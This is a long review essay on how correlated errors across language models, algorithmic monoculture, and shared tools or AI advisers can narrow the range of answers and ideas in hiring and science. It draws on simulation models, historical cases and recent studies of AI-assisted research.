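A developer's name is a crude guide to how a model errs, and better guides may exist. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 38 models' replies to 100 open-ended prompts by compressing them. Two texts share some structure if they shrink more when compressed together than when compressed separately. They removed the shared structure that the texts' length and mix of characters would explain, and treated the rest as a sign of how differently two models produce their answers.

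Tieman and Markou then picked the 200 most diverse of 501,942 possible sets of five models and compared them with sets of similar accuracy on ten benchmarks. Under majority vote, the diverse sets gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, against 12.7 for the comparison sets, and 72.4 right answers, against 71.6. Differences in the meaning of the replies predicted shared errors less well. Once Tieman and Markou held structure fixed, models whose replies differed more in meaning did not share fewer wrong answers.

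Chen also found that, among models of similar quality, a mixed group with less correlated errors beat repeated answers from one model. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proposes a method for choosing a group's members based on correlation as well as accuracy. It treats each model's errors as the result of one factor common to all models and another specific to that model. Chen's results suggest that statistical models of this kind underestimate how often all the AI models fail together.

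Studies that compare the diversity of different sets of models need to use equally accurate sets, because some measures of diversity mostly track how weak the models are. Donghwan Kim's *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) audited five such measures. One is the share of questions that at least one of two models gets wrong. Two models that make identical mistakes on 40 percent of questions score 0.4 on this measure, while two models that each err on a different 10 percent score only 0.2. Across three benchmarks, its correlation with the models' average error rate was 0.97 to 0.99.

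Donghwan Kim also counted how often a vote among three models beat the best of the three. It did so in 9.95, 4.68 and 0.61 percent of the possible sets on the three benchmarks. This test is severe because it picks the best model with hindsight. When Kim picked the best model on half of the questions and ran the comparison on the other half, the vote won in 16, 13 and 3 percent of sets. On two of the benchmarks, voting tended to help more when pairs of members were seldom wrong together, even after adjustment for accuracy, though this follows partly from arithmetic.

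Tieman and Markou matched their sets for accuracy, so the audit does not undermine their result. But the gain they found was about one wrong answer in ten, far less than if the errors had been independent.

### Why models make the same mistakes

Models from the same family share developers, methods and often data, and in most studies their errors are somewhat more correlated. The difference is usually small:

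| Study | Error correlation, same family | Error correlation, different families |
|---|---|---|
| Chen, mixed benchmarks | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, one harder benchmark | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Kohli, sentence pairs | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, first probe | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, second probe | 0.42 | 0.35 |

Each of the three most correlated pairs in Kohli's panel combined models from different developers, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Opus 4.5's answers on Colombian law were more like Gemini's than Claude Sonnet 4.5's. The study of numerical estimates found no clear family effect.

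Models' accuracy can affect how often they share errors more than whether they come from the same company. Kim and colleagues found that, on the smaller of their two leaderboards, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, agreement rose by about 13 points. On the larger leaderboard the effects were closer in size, with about 7 points for a shared company, 8 for a shared architecture (the basic design of the network) and 5 for higher accuracy.

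Better models may make more similar mistakes because they have stopped making careless ones and now fail only on hard or misleading questions. This is probably only part of the explanation, since Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes were only slightly more alike on harder questions. The trend was stronger among models with extra training to follow instructions, so later stages such as preference training may contribute. Models with a quite different architecture did not clearly avoid the trend.

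Shared training data is an obvious possible cause of shared errors, but its effect is hard to test. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions both missed, though the researchers knew of no public statement linking the two. Tieman and Markou suspect that developers are converging on the same data and methods, and that some train their models on other models' output. All these studies compare finished models, so they cannot separate the effect of data from the effects of everything else developers have in common. Goel and colleagues note that a proper test would require making a model less similar to others without making it worse, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

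### When everyone adopts the better algorithm

Shared errors can do harm even if nobody pools the answers. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, modeled two firms that each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each firm can rank the applicants with its own staff or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. They proved that both firms can have good reason to adopt the algorithm even though both would make better hires if neither did.

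Suppose one of three applicants is good and the other two are equally poor. A firm's own staff rank the good applicant first 50 percent of the time, second 25 percent and third 25 percent. An algorithm ranks the good applicant first 60 percent of the time, second 20 percent and third 20 percent.

- If both firms use the algorithm, they hire its top two choices, so one of them gets the good applicant 80 percent of the time.
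- If both use their own staff, the first firm succeeds 50 percent of the time. When it fails, one poor applicant is gone, and the second firm's independent ranking favors the good applicant over the other poor one 62.5 percent of the time. Together they succeed 81.25 percent of the time.

Yet neither firm wants to give up the algorithm. If its rival uses the algorithm, a firm gets the good applicant 40 percent of the time with the algorithm and 37.5 percent with its own staff. If the rival relies on staff, the figures are 47.5 and about 40.6 percent.

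Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem requires two conditions. First, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best applicant, a ranking's first choice must still be better on average than its second. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when the first firm's ranking is less accurate. Then, however accurate the firms' staff are, some more accurate algorithm produces the paradox. A sufficiently accurate algorithm avoids it, because even its second choice is usually right. The theorem does not show that the loss is large. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and finds no grave risk to overall welfare there.

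Shared algorithms could also harm the people being ranked, if the same people are rejected everywhere. In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues examined whether this happens, calling it outcome homogenization. Kim and colleagues measured a form of it with real resumes, in simulated markets where each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent got none. If all the firms used one model for the same job, they would interview the same quarter of applicants and exclude the other three quarters. Some of the excluded applicants may be unsuited to the job, so random choice is a harsh standard for comparison.

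Kim and colleagues also simulated markets in which each firm could hire only one person. Firms did worst when they all used the same language model, as the theory predicts. They did best when each used one of five recent models from different companies. Those models' errors were more correlated than those of models picked at random, but their greater accuracy more than made up for this. Applicants who found jobs did better on average under a single model, because every firm ranked the same people highly and those people had more offers to choose from.

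### What a deployer can do

Before paying for a panel, a deployer can grade the models' answers to a sample of its own questions and record which models get each one wrong. Chen's ceiling, the share of questions that at least one model gets right, then limits how much a vote or router could gain over the best model. If the best model is right on 90 percent of the questions and all the models fail together on 6 percent, the gain cannot exceed 4 percentage points. The actual gain may be much smaller. On Chen's mix of standard benchmarks, the best model scored 92.3 percent and the ceiling was 96.7 percent, but four routers gained almost none of the 4.4-point difference. The panel should also have to beat the best single model, chosen on one part of the sample and tested on another.

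Disagreement between models is still a useful warning. Kohli's panel was right 90.9 percent of the time when it was unanimous and 63.1 percent when it was split. Reviewing every split verdict would have meant checking 681 of the 1,000 items. It would have caught about 250 of the panel's roughly 280 mistakes but missed the 29 unanimous ones. A deployer who sends only disagreements to human reviewers will never learn how common unanimous mistakes are, so reviewers should also see a random sample of the unanimous verdicts.

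Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial test for shared errors that needs no answer key. The test gives each checker a claim and its opposite, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. If two checkers each accept both claims, they share at least one error. After correction for the checkers' tendency to answer "yes", the test detected 30 to 78 percent of the false agreement in their text verdicts, depending on the data. It cannot detect a shared error when both checkers accept the false claim and reject the true one.

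A different source of evidence may help more than another model. The models in the Colombian test answered from memory, and Manrique and colleagues expect connecting them to legal sources to help more than taking votes. Even so, earlier research they cite found that commercial legal tools with access to sources gave wrong answers to 17 to 33 percent of queries.

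## Keeping rival hypotheses alive in science

If every scientist works on the theory that looks best, nobody will find out whether a rival is better. Like the firms that all adopt the more accurate hiring algorithm, each scientist makes a sensible choice, but the community may do worse. The community can therefore gain if some members work on a theory that most of them, perhaps rightly, consider less likely. However, most of the ideas pursued this way will be wrong, and outsiders can exploit the lasting disagreement.

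### The division of cognitive labor

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, illustrates the problem using the theory of phlogiston, a substance that eighteenth-century chemists thought burning objects give off. Almost every chemist in Europe favored the theory in 1774, and by 1804 it had been abandoned. If all of them had weighed the same evidence perfectly, they would have switched together when the odds moved from 51–49 in favor of phlogiston to 49–51 against. With the evidence so close, a community would do better to divide its work between the rival theories. Even a theory with poor prospects can be worth a few scientists' effort. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists argued that moving the continents would take impossibly large forces, but Alexander du Toit and a few other geologists kept developing Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift, which turned out to be right.

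Kitcher's model concerns chemists who want to find the structure of a molecule and can use either of two methods. Suppose there are 20 chemists. With unlimited staff, method I would succeed 60 percent of the time and method II 30 percent, and the two never both succeed. The first chemist to use a method realizes 18 percent of its potential, and each further chemist adds 18 percent of what remains. With n chemists, the chance of success is then:

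- method I: 0.6 × (1 − e^(−0.2n))
- method II: 0.3 × (1 − e^(−0.2n))

A chemist working alone would succeed 10.9 percent of the time with method I and 5.4 percent with method II, so anyone who ignores what the others are doing picks method I. If all 20 chemists pick it, they succeed 58.9 percent of the time. But the twentieth chemist adds only about 0.2 percentage points to the group's chance of success, while the first to try method II would add 5.4. The best division is 12 chemists on method I and 8 on method II, which succeeds 78.5 percent of the time.

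Kitcher then supposes that the chemists care only about winning a prize, and that everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of getting it. When all 20 use method I, each has a 2.9 percent chance of the prize, and the first to switch to method II would have a 5.4 percent chance. In this example, chemists keep switching until 15 use method I and 5 use method II, when nobody can gain by switching. The community then succeeds 76.0 percent of the time, which is close to the best possible and higher than if the chemists cared only about using the best method.

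Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, gives a similar explanation for a real custom, the priority rule. The first scientist to make a discovery gets the credit, and those who were about to make it get little or none. This makes a crowded line of research less attractive. Strevens argues that the rule distributes scientists efficiently when a second success would bring society little additional benefit.

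But a second success is often valuable because it shows that the first was not a mistake. Romero (2017), in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, objects that the defense of the priority rule assumes that first findings are reliable, and that the rule itself discourages scientists from checking them.

The models also assume that scientists know how promising each method is and how many colleagues are using it. According to Michael Weisberg's project page *Division of Cognitive Labor*, the models' conclusions no longer hold after small changes to two of their assumptions. Kitcher argues that scientists often have a rough sense that a method is overcrowded, and that this may be enough. He also identifies a case in which the prize doesn't draw scientists to an alternative method. If a method is useless until several people work on it, nobody gains by switching alone, and the whole community may stay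 on the more popular method. A laboratory director who can move an entire team may then be the only person able to start the alternative.

### Zollman's model of shared results

Scientists usually have to discover how promising a theory is, and they learn much of this from one another. In 2007 the philosopher Kevin Zollman published a model of this process, which helped to start the field of network epistemology. Zollman (2025) defines the field as the study of how the structure of a social network affects the way people acquire, pass on and abandon beliefs. The model works as follows:

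1. There are two treatments for a disease. Everyone knows that treatment A cures 50 percent of patients. Treatment B is new and cures either 50.1 or 49.9 percent. The true figure is 50.1, but the scientists do not know this.
2. Each scientist starts with a random degree of confidence that B is better.
3. In each round, every scientist gives 1,000 patients whichever treatment they think is better.
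4. They revise their confidence by Bayes' rule, using their own results and those of their neighbors in the network.
5. The simulation ends when everyone uses A, or when everyone is almost certain that B is better.

Patients who receive treatment A provide no evidence about treatment B. So if all the scientists come to prefer A, they stop collecting the evidence about B that could correct them.

A small example shows how sharing results can cause this. Suppose eight of ten scientists favor A, and the other two, who are 53 percent confident that B is better, each test B on 1,000 patients. One cures 502. The other is unlucky and cures only 480, and a result at least that bad happens about one time in ten. Under Bayes' rule, each cure multiplies the odds that B is better by 0.501/0.499, or about 1.004, and each failure divides them by the same number. If everyone sees both results, the two scientists'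 confidence in B falls to 49.4 percent, they switch to A, and nobody tests B again.

Now suppose the ten scientists form a ring, each seeing only their two neighbors' results, and the two who favor B are on opposite sides. The unlucky one still gives up, but the other's confidence rises to 53.4 percent. That scientist keeps testing B, and the neighbors see the results.

Zollman compared networks of three to ten scientists and found that the networks with more links reached agreement faster but were more often wrong. Fewer links help by allowing transient diversity, which is disagreement that lasts long enough for the scientists to test the alternatives before they agree.

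Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, found that this benefit occurs only in a narrow range of conditions. They compared the ring with a complete network, in which everyone sees all the results, and ran at least 10,000 simulations for each setting. With ten scientists and 1,000 patients per round, the ring's advantage was below 2 percentage points when B cured 51 percent of patients, and it disappeared at 52.5 percent. It also shrank as the community grew. With 100 scientists and a cure rate of 50.1 percent, the ring reached the right answer 100 percent of the time and the complete network 99.12 percent, but the ring took an average of 1,977 rounds, compared with 20 for the complete network.

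The ring helps most when the treatments are nearly equal, the community is small and each batch of patients is small. All three conditions make good evidence scarce, so limiting communication would withhold data from scientists when they have the least of it. With batches of 1,000, the ring makes a noticeable difference only if the worse treatment cures at most about one fewer patient per hundred. Rosenstock and colleagues never found that the ring led to worse results in the end, only that it took longer. They suggest that scientists could instead share everything but demand more data before dropping a theory, or keep testing both theories for longer.

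### The bacterial theory of stomach ulcers

Zollman's historical example is the peptic ulcer, a sore in the lining of the stomach or upper intestine. From the late nineteenth century, some researchers suspected bacteria and others blamed stomach acid. In 1954 the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria in the stomachs of 1,180 people, but his method was unsuitable for detecting the spiral bacteria that cause most ulcers. Zollman argues that Palmer's study was so widely read and so convincing that it ended research on the bacterial theory. For decades afterward, doctors treated ulcers mainly by reducing acid. Robin Warren saw the bacteria in 1979, and Barry Marshall later swallowed a culture of them to persuade skeptics. They won a Nobel Prize in 2005.

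Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, checked how much research on bacterial causes there was for Palmer to end. They searched 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from 1943 to 1953. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and only one discussed the idea in any detail. By comparison, 145 contained the string "acid". The bacterial theory had lost most of its support before Palmer's study appeared. Earlier researchers had blamed the wrong microbes, and others could not reproduce their results. Surgeons had also found that cutting the nerve that controls acid secretion relieved ulcers, and many doctors had come to believe that stress caused them.

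The search covered one database and one language, so it may have missed some bacterial research, but the result is lopsided enough to undermine the usual account. Radomski and colleagues doubt that historians will easily find another case in which scientists dropped a good theory because misleading results spread too well. A widely read study also has more readers who might notice its flaws. A paper that Palmer cited had already warned about the staining method.

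Isolation can help dissenters resist the majority view, but it may also keep them from correcting it. Ulcer research may have suffered from too little communication in this way. John Lykoudis, a doctor in Greece, began treating ulcer patients with antibiotics in 1958, apparently with success, but he could not get his results published and was eventually fined.

Neural networks, now the basis of language models, are another example of a neglected rival. Duede and Evans (2024), in *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science*, recount how early successes with symbolic AI, which follows explicit rules, drew interest and funding away from neural networks for decades. But computers of the time were too weak to train large networks, so more funding might not have brought success much earlier.

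### Ways to delay agreement

In *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, Wu and O'Connor (2021) compare several ways to keep a community from settling on an answer too soon. Each improves the final answer in some version of Zollman's model or a related one, usually by slowing agreement.

| Method | Why rival theories last longer | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Less communication | One misleading result discourages fewer people | Scientists learn slowly from useful data |
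| Stubbornness or mild confirmation bias | Scientists keep testing a theory after bad results | Stronger forms can divide a community permanently |
| Ignoring a marginalized group's results | The dominant group has less evidence, so it explores for longer | It is unjust, and mainly the marginalized group learns more |
| Secrecy in industry | Outside scientists have less evidence, so they explore for longer | Only the secretive firms benefit |
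| Funding for unpopular theories | Some scientists can afford to work on them | Funders may not know which theories deserve it |

These methods can do harm when combined. In Zollman's later simulations, stubborn scientists in a sparse network learned so slowly that they failed to agree.

Wu and O'Connor prefer funding because it can support a minority without hiding evidence from anyone. A funding agency could give most of its money to the leading theory and long-term grants to a few laboratories that study its rivals. If reviewers disagree about which rivals are promising, the agency could choose among the acceptable proposals by lottery. Wu and O'Connor also recommend paying more attention to scholars whose work others tend to ignore. Their preference for funding seems right, though it rests on reasoning from simple models rather than a trial of such policies. Support for rival theories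 also has a limit in medicine, because doctors should not give patients a treatment they believe is worse just to keep a theory alive.

Each scientist can also keep both theories in mind. *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026) describes a simulation of scientists who hold the phlogiston and oxygen theories side by side and support each to some degree. Eight of them observed how much gas a burning substance takes up, and eight observed how its mass changes, which the two theories disagree about. When they shared only what each theory would predict, the gas observers came to favor phlogiston and the mass observers oxygen. When they also shared how strongly they supported each theory, both groups favored oxygen. So a community can stay divided despite regular communication if its members exchange predictions but not their reasons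 for preferring one theory. Hallgren and colleagues suggest that AI systems used in science should also be able to hold several theories at once.

### Manufactured doubt

While scientists disagree about a finding, its opponents have time to exploit the disagreement. In December 1953, the heads of American tobacco companies met to respond to evidence that smoking causes cancer, and they decided to counter it with their own science. The following year, their new research committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers a pamphlet that emphasized favorable studies. The companies also funded research and published only the results that supported their position.

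*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) adds this strategy to Zollman's model. The policy makers start out doubting that B is better, do no experiments, and listen to some of the scientists. A propagandist sees all the scientists' results and passes on to the policy makers only those that make B look worse, without altering them. In many simulations, the scientists correctly became almost certain that B is better, while the policy makers became almost certain that it is worse.

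Honest results can mislead a policy maker if a propagandist chooses which ones to share. Suppose 20 scientists each give treatment B to ten patients per round, and it cures 55 percent of patients. On average, a study has one more success than failure. By chance, though, about 26 percent of studies have more failures than successes, by three on average. The propagandist therefore has about five such studies to share each round, with a combined excess of about 16 failures. A policy maker who also hears directly from ten scientists gets an average excess of only ten successes from their studies, and so moves toward the wrong answer. To move toward the right one, the policy maker would have to listen to at least 16 of the 20 scientists.

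Larger studies are a strong defense. With 100 patients per study, the average study has ten more successes than failures. The propagandist can still collect about 16 more failures than successes per round, but listening to just two scientists is enough to outweigh that. Small, cheap studies make published results more varied, and the propagandist needs that variety.

Weatherall and colleagues found that funding new studies and hiding the unfavorable ones also works, though often less well than promoting other people's results. Inventing data is unnecessary and riskier. Journalists who try to be fair by giving both sides equal space can unintentionally have a similar effect when most of the evidence supports one side. Weatherall and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a biased source shares data with the scientists themselves. In that work, scientists do best when they are highly connected,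 which is the opposite of Zollman's result.

Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can reliably tell harmful dissent from useful dissent. In 2015, Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner proposed a test, mainly with climate science in mind. They argued that dissent is harmful when four conditions hold together:

- Wrongly rejecting the accepted hypothesis would have severe consequences.
- The dissenting research breaks established scientific standards.
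- The research puts avoiding costs to producers ahead of avoiding risks to the public.
- Those costs and risks fall largely on different people.

Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann reject such tests in *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018). They argue that scientists reasonably disagree about standards and which risks are acceptable, and that attempts to suppress bad dissent are likely to discourage good dissent too. They would rather address people's reasons for distrusting scientists.

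In the tobacco model, the studies that the propagandist promotes can meet every scientific standard, so Biddle and Leuschner's test would not identify them as harmful. The propagandist deceives by choosing which studies to promote, and nobody can detect this by examining one study at a time. Publishing all results and judging them together would counter the deception without requiring anyone to decide which dissenters are sincere. People could still misrepresent the full record, but their selection would be easier to expose.

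### Evidence from biomedical research

Simulations cannot show how often real communities settle too early. Two large studies of biomedical research come closer, although neither tests Zollman's model directly.

In *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results* (2019), Valentin Danchev, Andrey Rzhetsky and James Evans used results from a large automated experimental program to check 51,292 published claims that a particular drug raises or lowers the activity of a particular gene. Claims made in a single paper matched the experimental results 19.0 percent more often than expected by chance, and claims made in several papers 45.5 percent more often. Among 2,493 claims with at least two published findings, agreement between papers was a better sign that a claim was true when the papers came from independent teams using different methods. Claims from centralized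 communities, where the same authors appeared on many papers and used similar methods, were less likely to hold up.

The formula for the effective number of judges predicts this, since shared methods and authors make errors more correlated. Duede and Evans describe how scientists who grow closer trust one another's confirmations more, even as those confirmations become weaker evidence. However, the study by Danchev and colleagues is observational, and centralized communities may differ in other ways, such as working on harder questions. The automated experiments can also be wrong, and a claim may fail to match them because it holds only in another kind of cell.

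In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin used the early deaths of 452 eminent life scientists as a natural experiment, comparing their specialties with similar ones whose leading figures were still alive. After a death, the scientist's former collaborators published about a fifth fewer papers in the specialty, while other scientists published 8.6 percent more. The newcomers' papers drew on different earlier research and were unusually likely to become highly cited.

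Because the timing of a death has little to do with the state of a field, this is better evidence of causation than a comparison of centralized and decentralized fields. It suggests that a dominant scientist's presence can keep outsiders with other ideas away. Few of the stars controlled journals or grants when they died, so they seem rarely to have blocked rivals directly. Outsiders may instead have been reluctant to challenge them. The newcomers' success was measured by citations, which reflect influence, so it does not establish that the stars had been wrong.

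## How AI tools change the range of ideas scientists pursue

A field can also lose rival ideas because its members all use the same tools. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, warned that AI could have this effect by leading scientists to favor questions that suit it. They call the result a monoculture of knowing, in which a few methods and kinds of question crowd out the rest.

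Suppose one laboratory studies a disease with an AI program that finds patterns in genetic data, and another interviews patients about their working lives. If the program leads to quick publications, the second laboratory may switch to it. Both laboratories will then test many hypotheses about genes and none about work. Messeri and Crockett describe an illusion of exploratory breadth, in which scientists believe they are exploring every testable hypothesis but explore only those that AI can test. They expect this to make science less innovative and more prone to error.

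They were warning about tools that few scientists then used heavily. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed over 600 scientists, nearly half of whom reported using some form of AI every day. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analyzed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Scientists looking for a research direction often asked it what to investigate, but they usually supplied the specific research question themselves. If AI advice narrows research, it probably does so mainly when scientists choose a direction. Google staff wrote much of the first study, and OpenAI staff wrote much of the second.

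### Papers that use AI

In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in six natural sciences. They trained a language model to recognize, from a paper's title and abstract, whether its authors had used AI. The model flagged 310,957 papers, or 0.75 percent. Most of the period covered came before chatbots. *Nature* published the study in January 2026.

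Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not, received 4.84 times as many citations, and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier.

Hao and colleagues measured the range of topics by representing each paper as a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They drew random batches of papers that used AI and of papers that did not, and measured the diameter of the region each batch covered. The diameter was 4.63 percent smaller for the papers that used AI. The difference appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70 percent of their subfields.

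Hao and colleagues also looked at groups of papers that cite the same earlier work. When the earlier work used AI, the later papers cited one another 22 percent less often. Hao and colleagues interpret this as a sign of "lonely crowds" of scientists who work on the same popular topics without engaging with one another. But a useful AI method may also attract citations from people in unrelated areas, who have little reason to cite each other. Consistent with this, the papers that cited AI work covered 3.46 percent more ground than those that cited other work.

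The 4.63 percent is a difference between two groups of papers, so it does not mean that science has narrowed by that much. Any set of papers that share a method would probably cover a narrower range than the rest, partly because their abstracts share terms such as "neural network". Hao and colleagues found that AI use was concentrated in topics with plenty of data. AI may have drawn scientists to those topics, or scientists already working on them may have been the first able to use it. An experiment could separate these explanations by giving AI tools to a random half of a group of scientists and comparing what each half then studied.

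The career advantages raise a similar problem, because productive scientists may adopt new tools sooner. Hao and colleagues still found the advantages when they compared scientists with similar early careers, but they acknowledge that they cannot fully establish causation.

### Whole fields

Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, looked for narrowing across whole disciplines, using the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. They measured how much the technical terms in pairs of papers differed. In physics and mathematics, the average difference hardly changed. In the health and life sciences, papers seemed to become more alike after 2022, but much of the similarity came from standard passages about licensing, data sharing and authors' roles. Removing 105 such phrases eliminated most of the decline in average difference.

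These results are compatible with those of Hao and colleagues. If fewer than one paper in a hundred uses AI, and those papers cover a 5 percent narrower range of ideas, the range of the whole field will barely change.

Computer science narrowed at an almost steady rate from 2015, slowing slightly after 2021. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, date the change to 2017, when researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. They took the ten most distinctive keywords from each of 7.2 million abstracts and calculated a Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all keywords are equally common and approaches 1 if a few account for nearly all uses. The coefficient had been steady since 1990, then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 within eight years. Over the same years, AI's share of computer-science papers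 grew from 40 to over 55 percent.

Lu and colleagues also counted 918,862 moves by researchers between AI, computer systems and theory, and 54 percent of them ended in AI. The other 46 percent include moves out of AI, so the net flow into AI could be as small as 8 percent of all moves.

Lu and colleagues treated every noun that appeared regularly in abstracts as an idea. New nouns became more common after AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition program, and again after the transformer, but became rarer later each time. The total number of nouns in use also fell at the end of each cycle, more sharply after the transformer. Lu and colleagues conclude that bigger breakthroughs use up more of the variety that the next one could come from. However, nouns are a crude measure of ideas, since a new name for an old technique would count as a new idea. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that too few years have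 passed since 2022 for a firm conclusion about language models.

The narrowing of computer science reflects AI's role as a subject of research more than its use as a tool. Researchers began crowding onto a successful approach before they had chatbots to consult. Kitcher's chemists would do the same if each ignored what the others were doing.

### Hypotheses written by language models

In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) took 121,640 recent papers in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science and extracted from each the puzzle its authors had tried to solve, the factual background and the authors' own hypotheses. They showed 26 language models only the puzzle and the background, asked for hypotheses, and invited each paper's authors to rate five of them. Of the 6,749 scientists who took part, 5,259 gave usable ratings.

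Nineteen of the models were ordinary chat models, and their hypotheses about a given puzzle tended to be similar. The other seven were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and their hypotheses were more varied. Bao and colleagues found no significant difference in diversity between the reasoning models' hypotheses and the human authors' own.

But even reasoning models rarely proposed a null hypothesis, which here means a prediction that an expected effect is absent, such as that a drug does not affect a certain gene. Human authors proposed one in only 0.8 percent of papers, and every model proposed them much less often. In 90.6 percent of the cases where the human authors proposed a null hypothesis, no model did. Bao and colleagues suspect that models learned this from the scientific literature, where negative results are scarce. Preference training seems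 a less likely cause, because models without it did not consistently propose more null hypotheses.

This gap matters because "no effect" is a rival to almost every hypothesis in these fields. But researchers propose null hypotheses so rarely that they would lose only a few by relying on models.

Scientists' own preferences may narrow research more. The scientists were most willing to pursue hypotheses that seemed likely to be true, and they gave novelty less than half as much weight. They also favored hypotheses that resembled their own. Bao and colleagues point out that a field can therefore narrow even if models offer it varied ideas. But the scientists knew the hypotheses came from AI, which may have affected their answers.

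Bao and colleagues searched the abstracts of 39 million papers in medicine and social science for statements that something had no effect or made no difference. The share of abstracts with such a statement had been rising before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and afterward it fell sharply. AI advice may have caused the drop, but so may a shift to larger data sets, which produce fewer inconclusive results.

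The literature that a model receives also affects how varied its ideas are. In *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026), researchers had models generate 20 research ideas from each set of papers. In 79.3 percent of the ideas, one or two papers were the main source for every part, from the motivation to the method of testing. In sets of eight papers, the paper listed first had 22 to 35 percent of the influence, compared with an equal share of 12.5 percent, even though the researchers shuffled the order. Groups of ideas that drew on more varied sources were more diverse. If a search tool puts the same well-known paper at the top of everyone's list, many scientists may get variations on one idea.

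### Research by AI agents

*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes an experiment by Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues in which AI agents carried out entire studies. Over twelve weeks, 936 agents run by 35 human laboratories produced 936 studies, mostly experiments on small language models. People set the topics and budgets but were not supposed to write code or edit papers.

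The agents readily reported that an idea had failed. Only 22.6 percent of their studies reported support for the main hypothesis. Once negative results received the same credit as positive ones, they were cited as often. So null results can be common even when null hypotheses are rare. However, the agents often misread null results. Of 552 abstracts reporting them, 68 percent treated the lack of a significant effect as proof that there was none.

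The AI agents produced fewer new ideas than human researchers. Their most popular subject was continual learning, or teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones. Only 20 percent of 125 agent studies on it introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem, compared with 90 percent of 166 human papers. This comparison favors the humans, because major conferences had selected their papers, while the agents' studies were unselected. When Ahmad and colleagues compared agent studies with ordinary human preprints, the agents scored only 0.39 points lower for novelty on a ten-point scale. But two Gemini models gave those scores from the text alone, and text-only AI judges proved unreliable elsewhere in the experiment, so the true gap in novelty is uncertain.

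About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models, so they may have approached problems in similar ways. Seeing one another's scores also made agents converge on an early leader instead of exploring, much as the scientists in Zollman's model can settle too soon when they share every result.

*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites earlier work in which research agents explored a narrower range of questions than people do. In another test, judges rated a language model's research ideas more novel than human researchers' ideas, but the advantage disappeared when experts carried the ideas out. These tests used models from 2024 and 2025, so they are weak evidence about the best models now.

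### When uniform advice helps

Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026), in *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, used a simulation to find out when a shared AI adviser helps a scientific community. In the main version:

1. Each of 100 research teams starts with random answers to 20 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to use a certain prediction method or test on a certain animal. Each combination has a score, and the value of each decision depends on nine others.
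2. Each team has the expertise to explore only ten of the decisions by itself.
3. In each round, a team has a 10 percent chance of looking at its contacts' strategies and copying the most successful one.
4. Otherwise, it either tries changing one decision itself or consults the AI, which can advise on ten "computational" decisions. The researchers vary how often teams consult it.
5. A team keeps a change only if its score improves. A failed attempt still uses up the round.

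The uniform AI recommends that every team copy the computational decisions of the team with the highest current score. These decisions may not suit a team whose other decisions are different. Suppose the leading team combines prediction method B with tests on human cells and scores 9, while another team combines method A with tests on mice and scores 8. If method B scores only 5 with mice, the second team wastes a round trying and rejecting the AI's advice. If method B instead scored one point more than method A with either kind of test, the advice would help every team that used A.

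The results depended on how far the computational decisions could be separated from the others. When at least 80 percent of the dependencies were between decisions of the same kind, uniform advice improved the teams' final scores, most reliably at low to moderate use. At 70 percent or less, it made little difference to scores at best, and heavy use lowered them. Uniform advice reduced the diversity of strategies by 25 percent on average. Sometimes diversity fell because teams were converging on better decisions, but with heavy use they tended to converge before finding the best ones.

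Uniform advice gave teams a fast start regardless of their expertise. Teams that could explore only five decisions themselves kept a small advantage to the end, but teams that could explore 15 often finished worse than they would have without AI. A university that judged such a tool by its early results could therefore miss the later harm.

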